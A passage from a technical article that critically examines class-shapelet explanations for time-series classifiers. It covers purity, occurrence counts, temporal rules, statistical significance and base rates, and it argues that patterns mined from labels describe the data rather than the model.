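In the ten-series example, the shapelet has a purity of 1 at a threshold of 1.0. At 1.3 it matches four A series and one B series, so its purity is 0.8. If the minimum purity were 0.95, a shapelet that matches 95 series of its class could also match up to five series of other classes. It would then no longer be a class-shapelet in the strict sense, and whoever presents it should say so.

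*Utilizing Temporal Patterns for Estimating Uncertainty in Interpretable Early Decision Making* (Ghalwash, Radosavljevic and Obradovic, 2014) describes a classifier that works this way, early distinctive shapelet classification (EDSC), which tries to label a series before all of it has arrived. EDSC learns a distance threshold for each shapelet and scores the shapelet by its purity, which the paper calls precision, combined with how many series it matches and how early. It then selects the best shapelet, removes the series that shapelet covers, and adds further shapelets only if they cover some of the remaining series. This produces a short list with little repetition. SETS has no comparable step, so many of its class-shapelets may cover the same few series.

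EDSC itself treats all matches alike, whether they are close or barely within the threshold. Ghalwash and colleagues add a measure of confidence that depends on the distance. If *δ* is the threshold, *d* the matching distance and *σ* the standard deviation of the measurement noise in the distance, the confidence that a series belongs to the shapelet's class is at least

$$\frac{(\delta-d)^2}{\sigma^2+(\delta-d)^2}\times purity(S)$$

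In the ten-series example with *δ* = 1.3 and *σ* = 0.3, the formula gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for the A series at distance 0.4 and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for the B series at 1.2. SETS would treat both as full occurrences and discard the shapelet because of the B series, despite its low score under this formula.

Purity also has to be compared with the class's share of the dataset. In ECG200, 66.5% of the heartbeats are normal, so a pattern that occurred at random would have a purity of about 0.665 for the normal class. Patterns with only a few matches can reach a purity of 1 by chance.

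### Distance, position and number of occurrences

SETS reduces each series to a yes or no, depending on whether the pattern occurs in it. The full list of distances between a shapelet and the windows of a series contains more information. Suppose the distances for two series are:

- first series: 2.1, **0.3**, 1.9, 2.2, 0.4, 2.0
- second series: 2.2, 2.0, 2.1, 1.8, **0.3**, 1.9

The smallest distance is 0.3 in both series, so it doesn't distinguish them. They differ in the position of the best match, which is the second window in one and the fifth in the other. They also differ in the number of matches at a threshold of 1.0, with two in the first series and one in the second.

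RDST passes all three values to its classifier. The position feature comes from an earlier method, Localized Random Shapelets, and the count is new in *Random Dilated Shapelet Transform*. The paper defines it as the number of windows whose distance is below a threshold *λ*:

$$SO(S,X) = |\{i : f(S,X)_i < \lambda\}|$$

Here *f*(*S*, *X*)<sub>i</sub> is the distance from shapelet *S* to the *i*-th window of series *X*. RDST picks one random series from the same class as the shapelet's source and computes the shapelet's distance to every window of that series. It then draws *λ* from between the 5th and 10th percentiles of these distances. A 96-step heartbeat sampled this way has 86 windows of length 11, of which about four to nine count as occurrences.

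The method counts these windows whether or not that series contains the pattern, and many may overlap. The count therefore doesn't show how many times the pattern appears, but it is still a useful input for a classifier, which only needs the count to differ between classes. The paper describes the method as a compromise between speed and accuracy, and mentions the alternative of using more series and choosing *λ* by an information measure. Anyone who wants counts for an explanation would also need to remove the overlaps.

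According to aeon's *Shapelet based time series machine learning*, the position and the count both depend on the length of a series, so they can reveal that length to the classifier. A recording that is twice as long has about twice as many windows in which to find a match, which also tends to lower its smallest distance. If one class has longer recordings, a pattern may seem typical of that class only because of their length. The documentation leaves users to decide whether to divide the position and the count by the length.

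The single-class filter misses any class that differs from the others only in when or how often a pattern occurs. If a bump appears once in every series of class A and three times in every series of class B, SETS discards it because it occurs in both classes, even though the number of occurrences would separate the classes perfectly.

### Rules that relate two shapelets

Classes can also differ in how patterns combine, even when each pattern occurs in several classes. *Temporal Rule-Based Counterfactual Explanations for Multivariate Time Series*, by Bahri, Li and colleagues, extends class-shapelets to such cases. Their method, TeRCE ("temporal rule counterfactual explainer"), looks for rules that each consist of two shapelets and a temporal relation between their occurrences, such as "A precedes B". The two shapelets can come from different dimensions, so TeRCE, unlike SETS, can describe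 a dip in one channel that follows a peak in another.

The relations come from Allen's interval algebra, which defines 13 possible relations between two time intervals. TeRCE needs only seven, because the other six are the same relations with the two intervals swapped.

| Relation | Condition |
|---|---|
| A precedes B | A ends before B starts |
| A meets B | A ends exactly where B starts |
| A overlaps B | A starts first, and B starts before A ends and ends after it |
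| A starts B | both start together, and A ends first |
| A finishes B | both end together, and A starts later |
| A contains B | A starts before B and ends after it |
| A equals B | both start and end together |

The rule-mining paper by the same group, which uses such rules to build a classifier, has a small example with three series. Shapelet A occurs in all three, so it can't distinguish them, but "A precedes B" holds only in the first. (Anyone who implements the paper's printed algorithm should correct its test for "precedes". It checks only that B starts after A, which would count every "meets" and "overlaps" as "precedes".)

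TeRCE first runs the shapelet transform on each dimension, with a limit of 30 minutes per dataset and a maximum shapelet length of a quarter of the series. Then, for each rule, meaning one relation between one pair of shapelets, it records in a binary vector which training series the rule holds in. In the paper, 0 means the rule holds and 1 means it doesn't, which reverses the usual convention but does not affect the next step.

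That step ranks the rules by Fisher score, which compares how much a feature varies between classes with how much it varies within them. If class *c* has *n*<sub>c</sub> series and the rule holds in a share *p*<sub>c</sub> of them, and in a share *p* of all series, the score is

$$F = \frac{\sum_c n_c\,(p_c-p)^2}{\sum_c n_c\,p_c(1-p_c)}$$

TeRCE keeps the highest-scoring rules, then discards those that hold in more than one class, and the rest are its class-rules. Because scoring comes first, this procedure can lose rules that are exclusive to one class, as ranking shapelets by information gain can. For example, a rule that holds in 49 of 50 class A series and 2 of 50 class B series scores about 7.6. A rule that holds in 5 class A series and no class B series scores only about 0.06, so it may be dropped before the exclusivity filter is applied.

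TeRCE builds its rules from all the extracted shapelets, which is essential because any rule that includes a shapelet found in only one class can hold only in that class, whatever the other shapelet is. The relation between two shapelets helps distinguish the classes only when both shapelets also occur in other classes. Checking whether they do takes no extra computation, since TeRCE already has the occurrences of each shapelet.

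In the Libras data, each series gives the horizontal and vertical position of a hand over 45 time steps. Bahri and colleagues show two class-rules from this dataset, one for the "tremble" movement and one for the "face-up curve". They draw each rule's shapelets at their original positions, so a viewer can see which stretches of the movement the rule combines. They don't report how many of the roughly 12 training series per class each rule holds in. This number matters because 100 shapelets form 4,950 pairs with 13 possible relations each, which gives 64,350 possible rules, and some will hold in only one class by chance.

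Some of the relations are also fragile. "Meets" turns into "precedes" or "overlaps" if one occurrence moves by a single time step. *Temporal Pattern Discovery for Accurate Sepsis Diagnosis in ICU Patients* (2017) describes an earlier interval-mining method with a small tolerance, so intervals that almost touch still count as meeting. An occurrence always has the length of its shapelet, so "A equals B" is possible only if the search picked two shapelets of the same length. "Precedes" is much less sensitive to such details, but it ignores the gap between the two patterns, which may be 1 step or 30. Roychoudhury, Zhou and Obradovic, in *Leveraging Subsequence-orders for Univariate and Multivariate Time-series Classification*, include this gap when searching for informative pairs.

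When a shapelet occurs more than once, the order a method finds between it and another shapelet can depend on which occurrences the method compares. If A occurs at steps 5 and 40 and B at step 20, the rule-mining paper's algorithm compares every pair and finds both "A precedes B" and "B precedes A". *FIBS* (2019), a framework for classifying sequences of events that have durations, uses only the first occurrence of each event and would find only "A precedes B".

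TeRCE also averages the positions of the two shapelets in each class-rule separately. If both averages came from the same pairs of occurrences, they would preserve the relation between the shapelets. For example, if A ends before B starts in every pair, A's average end is also before B's average start. But the paper describes averages over all occurrences of each shapelet, which may include some that are not part of the rule. Suppose A starts at step 5 and B at step 15 in one series, and A starts at step 50 in another series without B. The average start is then 27.5 for A and 15 for B, so TeRCE would insert B first even though the rule is "A precedes B".

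## Reading a single-class pattern as evidence about the data

A class-shapelet usually appears as a plot of the series it came from, with the matching stretch in colour and a caption giving the dimension, the starting step and the information gain. For the solar-flare data, Bahri and colleagues plot two class X shapelets, both from a dimension called total unsigned current helicity, which measures how strongly a region's magnetic field is twisted.

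Such a plot shows the pattern's shape but not how much evidence supports it. A pattern that occurs only in the series it was extracted from looks as convincing as one that occurs in 200 series of its class.

### What to print beside the pattern

A few numbers fix most of this. For the shapelet in the earlier ten-series example, at an occurrence threshold of 1.0, the caption could give:

- occurrences: 4 of 5 series in class A, 0 of 5 in class B
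- margin: the furthest match is at a distance of 0.9 and the nearest class B series at 1.2
- coverage: 80% of class A for this pattern, plus the figure for all class A shapelets together
- held-out data: the same counts for series that the search did not use

Coverage should be reported both for each shapelet and for all of them together, because different shapelets can occur in the same series. If two class X shapelets each occur in 10 of the class's 212 training series, together they cover 9.4% of the class if those series are all different, but only 4.7% if they are the same 10. The counts on held-out data matter most, because the search chose each shapelet for its performance on the training data.

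Some medical work already comes close to this. *Association mapping in biomedical time series via statistically significant shapelet mining* (Bock, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2018) plots its best patterns inside the patient records they came from, adds a p-value from held-out patients, and tabulates the matches in each class. *Enhancing statistical power in temporal biomarker discovery through representative shapelet mining* (Gumbsch, Bock and colleagues, 2020) also shades the region around each pattern that counts as a match. The shading can only be approximate because a Euclidean threshold limits the total deviation, so a window can leave the shaded band at one step and still match if it stays close at the others.

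### Sufficient for the class, but not necessary

A pattern that never occurs outside class X is sufficient to identify that class, and it is also necessary if every class X series contains it. The single-class filter checks only for matches in other classes, so passing it cannot show that a pattern is necessary.

A pattern that occurs in only one class is easy to confuse with one that is typical of that class. Bahri and colleagues call class-shapelets "characteristic of each dataset class" and define this as occurring in that class only. But "characteristic" ordinarily means typical, so a reader may take the plot of a class X shapelet as a picture of what happens before large flares in general.

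How wrong this is depends on the coverage, which the paper doesn't report. Suppose one of the patterns occurs in 10 of the 212 class X training series. The other 202 lack it, as do all of the roughly 736 series from the other classes. A training series has a 22.4% chance of being class X before one looks for the pattern and a 21.5% chance (202 in 938) after one fails to find it, so the pattern's absence is almost no evidence against class X.

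Finding the pattern in all 212 class X series would be much better evidence, but not proof. At 95% confidence, up to 1.4% of class X series in general could still lack it.

### Does the pattern forecast a flare?

Bahri and colleagues report that the two patterns occurred only under class X, and they infer that whenever one of them appears, "an extremely powerful solar-flare event is going to burst". They assume that a pattern that was sufficient for class X in the training data is also sufficient in all other data.

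The training data can't show that the pattern never occurs outside class X. If it occurs in a share *q* of all non-X series, the probability of finding no match among 736 of them is (1 − *q*)<sup>736</sup>, which is 5% when *q* is about 0.41%. Finding no matches is therefore compatible with a false-match rate anywhere from zero to about 0.41%, the 95% upper bound.

A rate of 0.4% sounds harmless, but its effect depends on how common class X is. If *p* is the share of class X among all cases and *c* is the share of class X series that contain the pattern, the probability that a detection is right is

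$$P(X \mid match) = \frac{c\,p}{c\,p + q\,(1-p)}$$

In the dataset, *p* is 22%. With 10 matches in 212 series, *c* is 4.7%, and even at the upper bound for *q*, a detection would be right about 77% of the time. But the dataset's classes are nearly equal in size, whereas powerful flares are rare, as the paper points out. Suppose X flares follow 1 in 1,000 recordings. Of a million recordings, 1,000 would precede an X flare, and about 47 of these would contain the pattern. About 4,070 of the other 999,000 would also contain it at the upper bound for *q*, so a detection would be right about 1% of the time.

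That would still be useful to a forecaster, because it raises the probability of an X flare roughly elevenfold, but it isn't a forecast that one will happen. For detections to be right at least half the time, the false-match rate would have to be below 0.005%. Showing this at 95% confidence would require about 63,000 non-X series without a match.

The true rate could well be lower than the bound, because in practice most non-X recordings presumably come from quiet regions, which should resemble the run-up to an X flare less than the dataset's M-class recordings do. But the bound assumes that the pattern was chosen before it was checked on the 736 series, and SETS selected it because it had no matches there. About 5% of patterns with a true false-match rate of 0.4% have no match among 736 series by luck, and the filter keeps these.

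### Exclusive by chance

Some patterns with no relation to the classes also end up in a single class. Take ten series, five per class, and a pattern that occurs in four of them at random. There are 210 ways to choose four series from ten. In 5 of them all four series are in class A, and in another 5 all four are in class B. The probability that the pattern looks exclusive is therefore

$$\frac{2\times 5}{210} \approx 4.8\%$$

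A search through 10,000 such patterns would find about 480 class-shapelets that have no real link to the classes. The shapelet in the ten-series example, with four class A matches and no class B match, has the same profile of matches as these.

More matches make luck a less likely explanation. In the solar-flare data, a pattern taken from a class X series always matches its own source, so only its other matches count as evidence. If those were spread over the training series at random, the chances of all of them being class X would be as follows:

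| Series matched, including the source | Chance that all are class X | Expected number per 10,000 such patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 22% | 2,230 |
| 3 | 4.9% | 495 |
| 5 | 0.24% | 24 |
| 10 | 0.00012% | 0.01 |

So whether exclusivity means anything depends on the number of occurrences, and readers can't judge it from a plot that omits that number. The table also makes the percentile threshold in tscf_eval look more reasonable. Each pattern has around 95 matches, so few will pass the filter, but chance is not a plausible explanation for any that do.

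These figures assume that the series are independent. If ten class X series all record the same active region of the Sun on the same day, ten matches are closer to one match as evidence. The candidates are not independent of each other either. When a pattern occurs in only one class by chance, shifted copies of it tend to do the same, so the number of false class-shapelets can be far above or below the average.

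### Held-out series and shuffled labels

The simplest remedy is to look for the pattern in series that were not used in the search. Bahri and colleagues set aside 30% of their data, or 407 series, of which about 91 are class X. They use these series to test counterfactuals but do not report how often the two class X shapelets occur in them. A pattern with 10 matches in the training data should occur in about four of the 91. If it occurred in four class X series and no others, chance would be a poor explanation, because four random matches would all be class X only about 0.2% of the time. This test would also involve only two patterns, instead of the thousands that the search went through.

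Held-out data gives a fairer estimate of the false-match rate, but not a tighter one. With no match among the 316 held-out non-X series, the 95% upper bound would be about 0.9%. If recordings of the same active region appear in both the training and held-out sets, the held-out series partly duplicate the training series.

Shuffling the labels shows how many class-shapelets the whole procedure finds by chance. One assigns the class labels to the series at random, repeats the ranking and the filter, counts the surviving class-shapelets, and does this a hundred times. If the real labels give 60 class-shapelets and the shuffled ones give anywhere from 40 to 75, chance alone could explain the 60. The distances between patterns and series don't depend on the labels, so a program that stores these distances can reuse them and skip the slowest step. Where several series come from one patient or one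 solar region, their labels should be shuffled as a block.

### Correcting for the number of patterns tried

Bock and colleagues' method, S3M ("statistically significant shapelet mining"), computes a p-value for each pattern. It cross-tabulates the series by class and by whether they match the pattern, then applies a chi-squared test. The p-value is the probability of an association at least this strong if matching were unrelated to class.

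A search tries so many patterns that tiny p-values turn up by accident. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate *α* by the number of tests. S3M tests every candidate at every useful distance threshold, so with *n* series of length *m* and pattern lengths from *a* to *b*, the cut-off becomes

$$\delta = \frac{\alpha}{n(n+1)\sum_{l=a}^{b}(m-l+1)}$$

For 100 series of 100 steps, a single pattern length already means about a million tests.

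SETS fixes its thresholds in advance, which makes the correction milder. Keeping the overall error rate at 5% while testing all 1.18 million candidates in one solar-flare dimension would require p-values below about 0.00000004. By the calculation behind the table above, a pattern would need 13 matches, all in class X, to reach that level. With only 10,000 candidates, 10 such matches would be enough.

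Bonferroni is stricter than it needs to be, because some patterns occur too rarely to ever reach significance. In the ten-series example, these are the smallest p-values that Fisher's exact test, a common alternative to chi-squared, can give:

| Series matched | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 0.008 |

With 10,000 candidates and an error rate of 5%, the Bonferroni cut-off is 0.000005, which no pattern can reach. But suppose only six of the candidates occur in exactly five series. At a cut-off of 0.05/6, or 0.0083, only these six could pass and so produce a false positive. The other 9,994 therefore need not count as tests. This argument, from the statistician Robert Tarone, lets S3M use a much more lenient cut-off while keeping the same guarantee against false positives.

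Bock and colleagues used S3M to search intensive-care records for patterns, two to three hours long, that distinguish 355 stays with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from 355 stays without it. With the chance of any false positive capped at 1% per vital sign, they found 200 significant patterns in heart rate, 514 in respiratory rate and 58 in systolic blood pressure. When they shuffled the labels, they found none. A competing shapelet method produced about 1,000 to 3,400 patterns per vital sign, none of them significant, but the comparison is unfair to that method because its patterns had to reach significance on the smaller held-out set, with a cut-off about 200,000 times stricter for heart rate.

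A pattern can be significant without being exclusive to one class. The most significant heart-rate pattern, a brief spell of instability, occurs in 163 of 237 training stays with sepsis and in 69 of 237 without. SETS would discard it because it occurs in both classes, but it is well supported and classified about 70% of stays correctly in both the training and the held-out data.

The base rate matters here too, and it can be calculated from the study's figures. Bock and colleagues drew their 355 controls from 21,079 eligible stays, so sepsis made up about 1.7% of the original mix. At that rate, about 4% of stays matching the heart-rate pattern would be sepsis cases.

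A significance test doesn't show why a pattern is associated with a class. Nurses and monitors recorded some vital signs at irregular intervals, so Bock and colleagues filled the gaps by carrying readings forward and backward in half-hour steps, which creates artificial flat stretches. If staff measure sicker patients more often, those patients' records will have fewer flat stretches, and a pattern of rapid change could reflect the measuring schedule instead of the disease. The best respiratory pattern is a sudden drop, although sepsis usually raises the breathing rate. Bock and colleagues present these findings as hypotheses to investigate further.

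The number of results is another difficulty. When Gumbsch and colleagues reran S3M on all the stays with an error rate of 5%, it returned 11,895 heart-rate patterns, 72,158 respiratory patterns and 104,863 blood-pressure patterns, most of them near-copies. Their own method, S5M, keeps only patterns that represent many others without resembling each other, which leaves 45, 24 and 56 respectively. It also drops the near-copies from the count of tests, which makes the cut-off more lenient. It is less clear that the 5% guarantee still holds after this step, because Tarone's argument covers patterns that could never have been significant, whereas S5M considers candidates in order of their p-values and so favours the version of each shape that happened to get the lowest one.

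Gumbsch and colleagues also applied S5M to hourly organ-failure scores. A fall of six points within three hours was associated with survival, and a constant score of 13 was associated with death. A search that z-normalises each window could not have found the second pattern, because z-normalisation makes all flat stretches look the same.

### Emerging patterns and contrast

The search for patterns present in one class and absent from another predates its use on time series. In data mining on tables, an emerging pattern is a combination of attributes that is much more common in one class than in another. Its strength is its growth rate, the fraction of the first class that contains it divided by the fraction of the second class that does. A jumping emerging pattern never occurs in the second class, so its growth rate is infinite. A class-shapelet is a jumping emerging pattern in which the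 attribute is "this shape occurs in the series" and the second class is all other classes merged into one.

An infinite growth rate has the same weakness as exclusivity. A pattern in 49 of 50 class A series and 2 of 50 class B series has a growth rate of 24.5, while a pattern in a single class A series and no class B series has an infinite one. Patterns with infinite growth rates are therefore worth reporting only if they occur in a minimum share of their own class's series, and the same applies to class-shapelets.

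Mercer, Alaee and colleagues, in *Matrix Profile XXIII*, build a form of this requirement into the score. They start from two long recordings, one that contains the behaviour of interest at least twice and one that doesn't contain it. For each window of length *l* in the first recording, they find the distance *d*<sub>+</sub> to the most similar other window in the same recording and the distance *d*<sub>−</sub> to the most similar window in the second. The contrast profile is

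$$CP = \frac{d_- - d_+}{\sqrt{2l}} = \sqrt{1-r_-} - \sqrt{1-r_+}$$

where *r*<sub>+</sub> and *r*<sub>−</sub> are the corresponding correlations, with negative values set to zero. A shape that recurs in the first recording with a correlation of 0.99, but has nothing closer than 0.5 in the second, scores 0.61. An ordinary heartbeat with a near-perfect match in both recordings scores about zero. So does a burst of noise, which has no good match in either.

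Mercer and colleagues contrast this with an older proposal that picked the window furthest from anything in the second recording, and so tended to return the noisiest stretch. The single-class filter has the same flaw, since a noisy stretch that resembles nothing else matches only its own source and so passes the filter. Requiring a second occurrence removes most of these cases. The contrast profile also needs no occurrence threshold, though a single stray example of the behaviour in the second recording can hide the pattern, much as one wrong label can with SETS.

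A pattern's high score on one sample does not show how well it holds up elsewhere. Mercer and colleagues took a high-scoring pattern from about half an hour of recordings of a sap-sucking insect and looked for its 100 closest matches in the rest of a 21-hour dataset. Seven percent of the matches came from the wrong behaviour, compared with 32% for a pattern chosen only because it recurred and 36.9% for guessing. Selecting for contrast between behaviours clearly helped, but the pattern was not exclusive to one behaviour.

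In another example, they compared four years of pedestrian counts from two places in Melbourne. The pattern unique to Bourke Street was a small spike at the quietest time of day. They acknowledged that this might be a coincidence, checked another 4.75 years of data, and found a handful of similar events. A Reddit user who had worked in the department store on that street suggested that the spikes were staff leaving during fire drills. The later data make the pattern credible, but the only evidence for the fire-drill explanation is one person's memory.

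### What people take from the plots

User studies of shapelet explanations are hard to find. The closest evidence is about other ways of marking or simplifying a series, and it suggests that many people learn very little from a plot alone.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed 200 participants wandering curves of 200 points. A curve's class depended on whether it contained a peak or a valley, either one 30 points wide, and a heatmap marked the location. Participants guessed which class "the AI" would choose, with feedback on the first 20 curves but not on the next 20. There was no real model, so the researchers knew exactly which points determined the class and could shift the heatmap away from them by a set amount.

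When the heatmap was in the right place, participants were right 69% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, though some did well and others stayed near chance. With 85% overlap, accuracy was 62.5%, but the difference is too uncertain to interpret. With 70% overlap, a shift of only nine steps, accuracy fell to 54% and nobody scored above 75%. SETS can misplace a pattern by more than nine steps when it averages positions, so a display should mark where the pattern actually occurs. Some participants predicted well but described the wrong pattern afterwards. Participants' ratings of the explanations correlated with their accuracy only when the heatmap was fully correct.

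A class-shapelet plot would be easier because it shows whether the class goes with a peak or a valley, but harder because people would have to judge by eye whether a new series contains the shape. A z-normalised search may count a ripple they can hardly see. *XAI for Time Series Classification* (2024), which tested example-based explanations on end users, gives reason not to expect high accuracy from people on time series. Håvardstun (2025) used the same kind of prediction task with simplified series, and the results supported the paper's proposed measures for judging when simplification helps.

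A written description may help where a plot isn't enough. Martí-Pérez, Bontveit and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn typical examples of each class into short written rules. They tested the rules with 20 people and with a language model standing in for the reader. The rules helped when the difference between the classes was clear and confined to one part of the series. Many class-shapelets capture this kind of difference, so a caption such as "a short dip near the end, in 4 of 5 series of this class and none of the other" might be useful.

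## What patterns mined from labels can say about a classifier

A class-shapelet reported with counts from held-out series can be good evidence about the data, but it isn't yet evidence about a classifier. SETS selects class-shapelets before it first queries the black box *f*, using only the training series, their labels and the search settings. Every classifier trained on the solar-flare data therefore gets the same class-shapelets, and so does an untrained network with random weights.

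The SETS search is random, so two runs can still produce different lists. Someone who ran it once for each of two networks could easily mistake this for a difference between the networks. Saving one list and reusing it for both networks avoids this.

Bahri and colleagues mostly present the class-shapelets as patterns that discriminate between the classes of the dataset, and look to the counterfactuals for insight into the model's decisions. But they also describe one step of SETS, which overwrites the class A shapelets in a series, as removing the shapelets that "swayed the model prediction" towards A. At that point nobody has checked whether those shapelets influenced *f*.

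### The model-randomisation check

Research on saliency maps, which give every pixel or time step a score, faced a similar problem. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test that involves computing the map for a trained network, replacing the network's weights with random ones, and computing the map again. If the two maps are alike, the method can't help anyone debug the network, because its output doesn't depend on what the network has learned.

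Adebayo and colleagues applied the test to a large image classifier, randomising its weights layer by layer from the output downwards. Maps of plain gradients changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular method, stayed almost the same and still looked like sensible explanations. They compare such methods to an edge detector, which can outline a bird in a photograph without a network or training data.

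Class-shapelets fail this test because the two results are identical. They should do better on the paper's second test, which compares a network trained on the real labels with one trained on shuffled labels. Shuffling the labels changes which patterns occur in only one class, so the list of class-shapelets changes too. Class-shapelets therefore depend on how the series are labeled, unlike the edges in a photograph.

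Adebayo and colleagues suggest asking which changes leave a method's output the same, and rejecting the method if any of those changes matters for the task. Replacing the classifier *f* leaves the class-shapelets the same. That doesn't matter to someone studying solar flares, but it rules out class-shapelets, on their own, as a tool for debugging a network that forecasts them.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the images. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label. Changing the data wouldn't help class-shapelets pass, because the procedure that finds them doesn't query the model. The same paper also compares two networks trained on the same images, one to recognise a shape and the other a digit. Class-shapelets could differ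 between these two networks, but only because the labels differ.

### True to the data or true to the model

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) discusses a related choice for Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the input features. The calculation measures how the expected output changes as more features become known, so it needs a way to fill in the unknown ones. The observational version fills in values that usually occur with the known features, while the interventional version fills them in independently of the known features.

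The interventional and observational versions can give different values to a feature that the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health-survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference as inputs. Body mass index was not an input, so its interventional value is zero, but its observational value is nonzero because it is correlated with the inputs.

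Chen and colleagues argue that the interventional and observational versions suit different questions. In a test with loan data, simulated applicants set their highest-ranked features to the average value, and their predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. In a test with gene data, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated drug response, and the observational ranking found more of them. The applicants needed an explanation true to the model, while the gene researchers needed one true to the data.

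Researchers still disagree about which version to use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes one group that recommends the interventional version for almost all uses and another that opposes it in risk management, arguing that it evaluates the model on inputs that never occur in practice. The same objection applies to any altered time series.

Class-shapelets are true to the data, even more so than observational Shapley values, which at least change when the model's outputs change. A solar physicist who wants to know what precedes large flares can use class-shapelets directly, because the question, like that of the gene researchers, is about the data. An operator who wants to know why a network has just issued an alarm needs an explanation of the model, as the loan applicants do.

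### Two perfect classifiers and one list of shapelets

Suppose every series has 100 steps. Class B series stay close to 0. Class A series stay close to 1, except for a bump ten steps wide that adds another 1 on average, so their mean is about 1.1. One classifier predicts A if it finds a bump anywhere. Another predicts A if the mean is above 0.5. Both classify every series correctly, in the training data and in new data from the same source.

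A z-normalised search lists the bump as a class-shapelet of A. The list is the same for both classifiers but correctly describes only one of them. Without z-normalisation, the search would also list flat stretches at a height of 1, which are far from anything in class B. The list would then contain both cues but would not show which classifier uses which.

To separate the classifiers, one needs series in which the two cues come apart. One test series has the bump on a baseline of 0, which gives it a mean of about 0.1. The other has no bump and a baseline of 1. These two series also identify two further classifiers that are perfect on the original data:

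| The classifier predicts A if the series has | Bump, baseline 0 | No bump, baseline 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a bump | A | B |
| a high mean | B | A |
| both | B | B |
| at least one of them | A | A |

No amount of extra test data from the original source would help, because the bump and the higher mean always occur together in that data.

### Classifiers that learned the other cue

Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, created this situation with real recordings. In two-class datasets, they added a spike to the first time step of every training series in one class and left the test series unchanged. On GunPoint, the motion-capture recordings with and without a gun, a ResNet's test accuracy fell from 90% to 49%, which is about chance. At least 24 of the 40 datasets they tested showed a clear effect.

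The spike changes only one step out of 150, so the dip that Ye and Keogh found presumably remains in the altered training data. A search for class-shapelets could find the dip again, and readers could mistake it for what the network learned, even though the network does no better than guessing when the spike is missing.

Ibarra and colleagues also show that the shortcut can be detected from the trained network. For each time step, they average the gradient of the loss over a class, then check whether a single step dominates. This method flagged the altered class in 19 of the 24 datasets and flagged nothing in networks trained on the original data. It requires access to gradients, and they tested it only on shortcuts one point wide.

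The competing cue can also occur naturally. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained sound classifiers on clips in which the target sound always came with a second sound, such as applause with laughter. No clips from the other classes contained the second sound. The researchers then tested each classifier on target clips with and without the second sound. The recall in the table is an average over target and non-target clips, so a classifier that always gives the same answer scores 0.5.

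| Target sound | Second sound | Recall with it | Recall without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 |
| Bird | Wind | 0.889 | 0.713 |
| Car | Male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 |
| Liquid | Female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 |
| Dog | Clock | 0.791 | 0.797 |

The first four drops are statistically significant. The classifier for liquid sounds does little better than chance when nobody is speaking. The dog classifier shows no sign of using the clock, but with only 50 test clips per class, a small effect could go unnoticed.

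In the training data, however, the clock was as exclusive to the dog clips as speech was to the liquid clips. A method that uses only the labels could therefore report both sounds as typical of their classes. That would be right about the liquid classifier but apparently wrong about the dog classifier, and the labels contain nothing to distinguish the two cases.

### Differences that no single shape captures

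The search could have found the cue in these examples, but other cues can't appear on a list of class-shapelets, or appear only in a form that is hard to recognise.

Normalising every window removes its mean and standard deviation. Henderson, Bryant and Fulcher (2023), in *Never a Dull Moment*, gave a linear classifier only these two numbers for each series. It beat chance on 69 of the 128 UCR datasets and classified every series correctly on two. One records the voltage in a circuit connecting an insect to its food, and each class has its own typical voltage. The task in the other is to tell whether the younger or the older of two actors is moving, and the younger one's hand position has a lower mean and varies less.

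Height can be the deciding cue even when both classes contain the same shape. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, generated series of random noise and raised a stretch of 60 time points by 1 in one class and by 2 in the other. Two standard deep networks reached accuracies above 90%, and they must have used the height, since the classes differed in no other way. Each input series was standardised as a whole, which preserves relative height. After window-by-window normalisation, the step has the same outline in both classes but is noisier in one of them.

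In *Time series saliency maps*, Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025) built a small network by hand to separate slow waves (around 1 Hz) from fast ones (around 4 Hz). They gave it one filter that passes only low frequencies and another that passes only high ones, so they knew exactly how it worked. Saliency scores for individual time steps rose and fell periodically and explained very little. When they computed the scores for frequencies instead, the relevant component stood out.

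Class-shapelets would do somewhat better than time-step scores here, because a full cycle of a slow wave doesn't match a fast one. But the waves within each class vary in frequency, so each shapelet would cover only series with frequencies close to its own, and the reader would have to infer from a page of wave fragments that the class consists of slow waves. If the classes were two kinds of noise, one smoother than the other, no waveform would recur often enough to give a shapelet good coverage.

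**Values at fixed positions.** In *Revisit Time Series Classification Benchmark*, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2025) shuffled the time steps of each dataset, using the same random order for every series. This destroys every contiguous shape, but the 40th value of each series, for example, still ends up in the same position. When they retrained a fast relative of ROCKET on the shuffled data, its accuracy improved or stayed the same, within the variation between runs, on 38 of 112 UCR datasets. Many of these datasets are closely aligned. In a set of food spectra, for example, each position represents the same wavelength in every series.

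The results on shuffled series and on means and standard deviations come from classifiers trained on the altered data. They show that a cue other than shape is *sufficient*, but a classifier trained on the original series may still use shapes. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (Swelam, Küken and colleagues, 2026) overlooks this when it concludes from the shuffling experiment that aligned values rather than order solve those tasks. It infers which cues a model uses from which cues are present in the data, and it is easy to make the same mistake when interpreting class-shapelets.

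A class can depend on a combination of patterns or on their absence. Suppose each class A series contains either both a dip and a peak or neither, while each class B series contains exactly one of them. Neither pattern is exclusive to a class, but knowing whether each is present is enough to determine the class. TeRCE's two-shapelet rules would cover the series that contain both patterns, but not those that contain neither.

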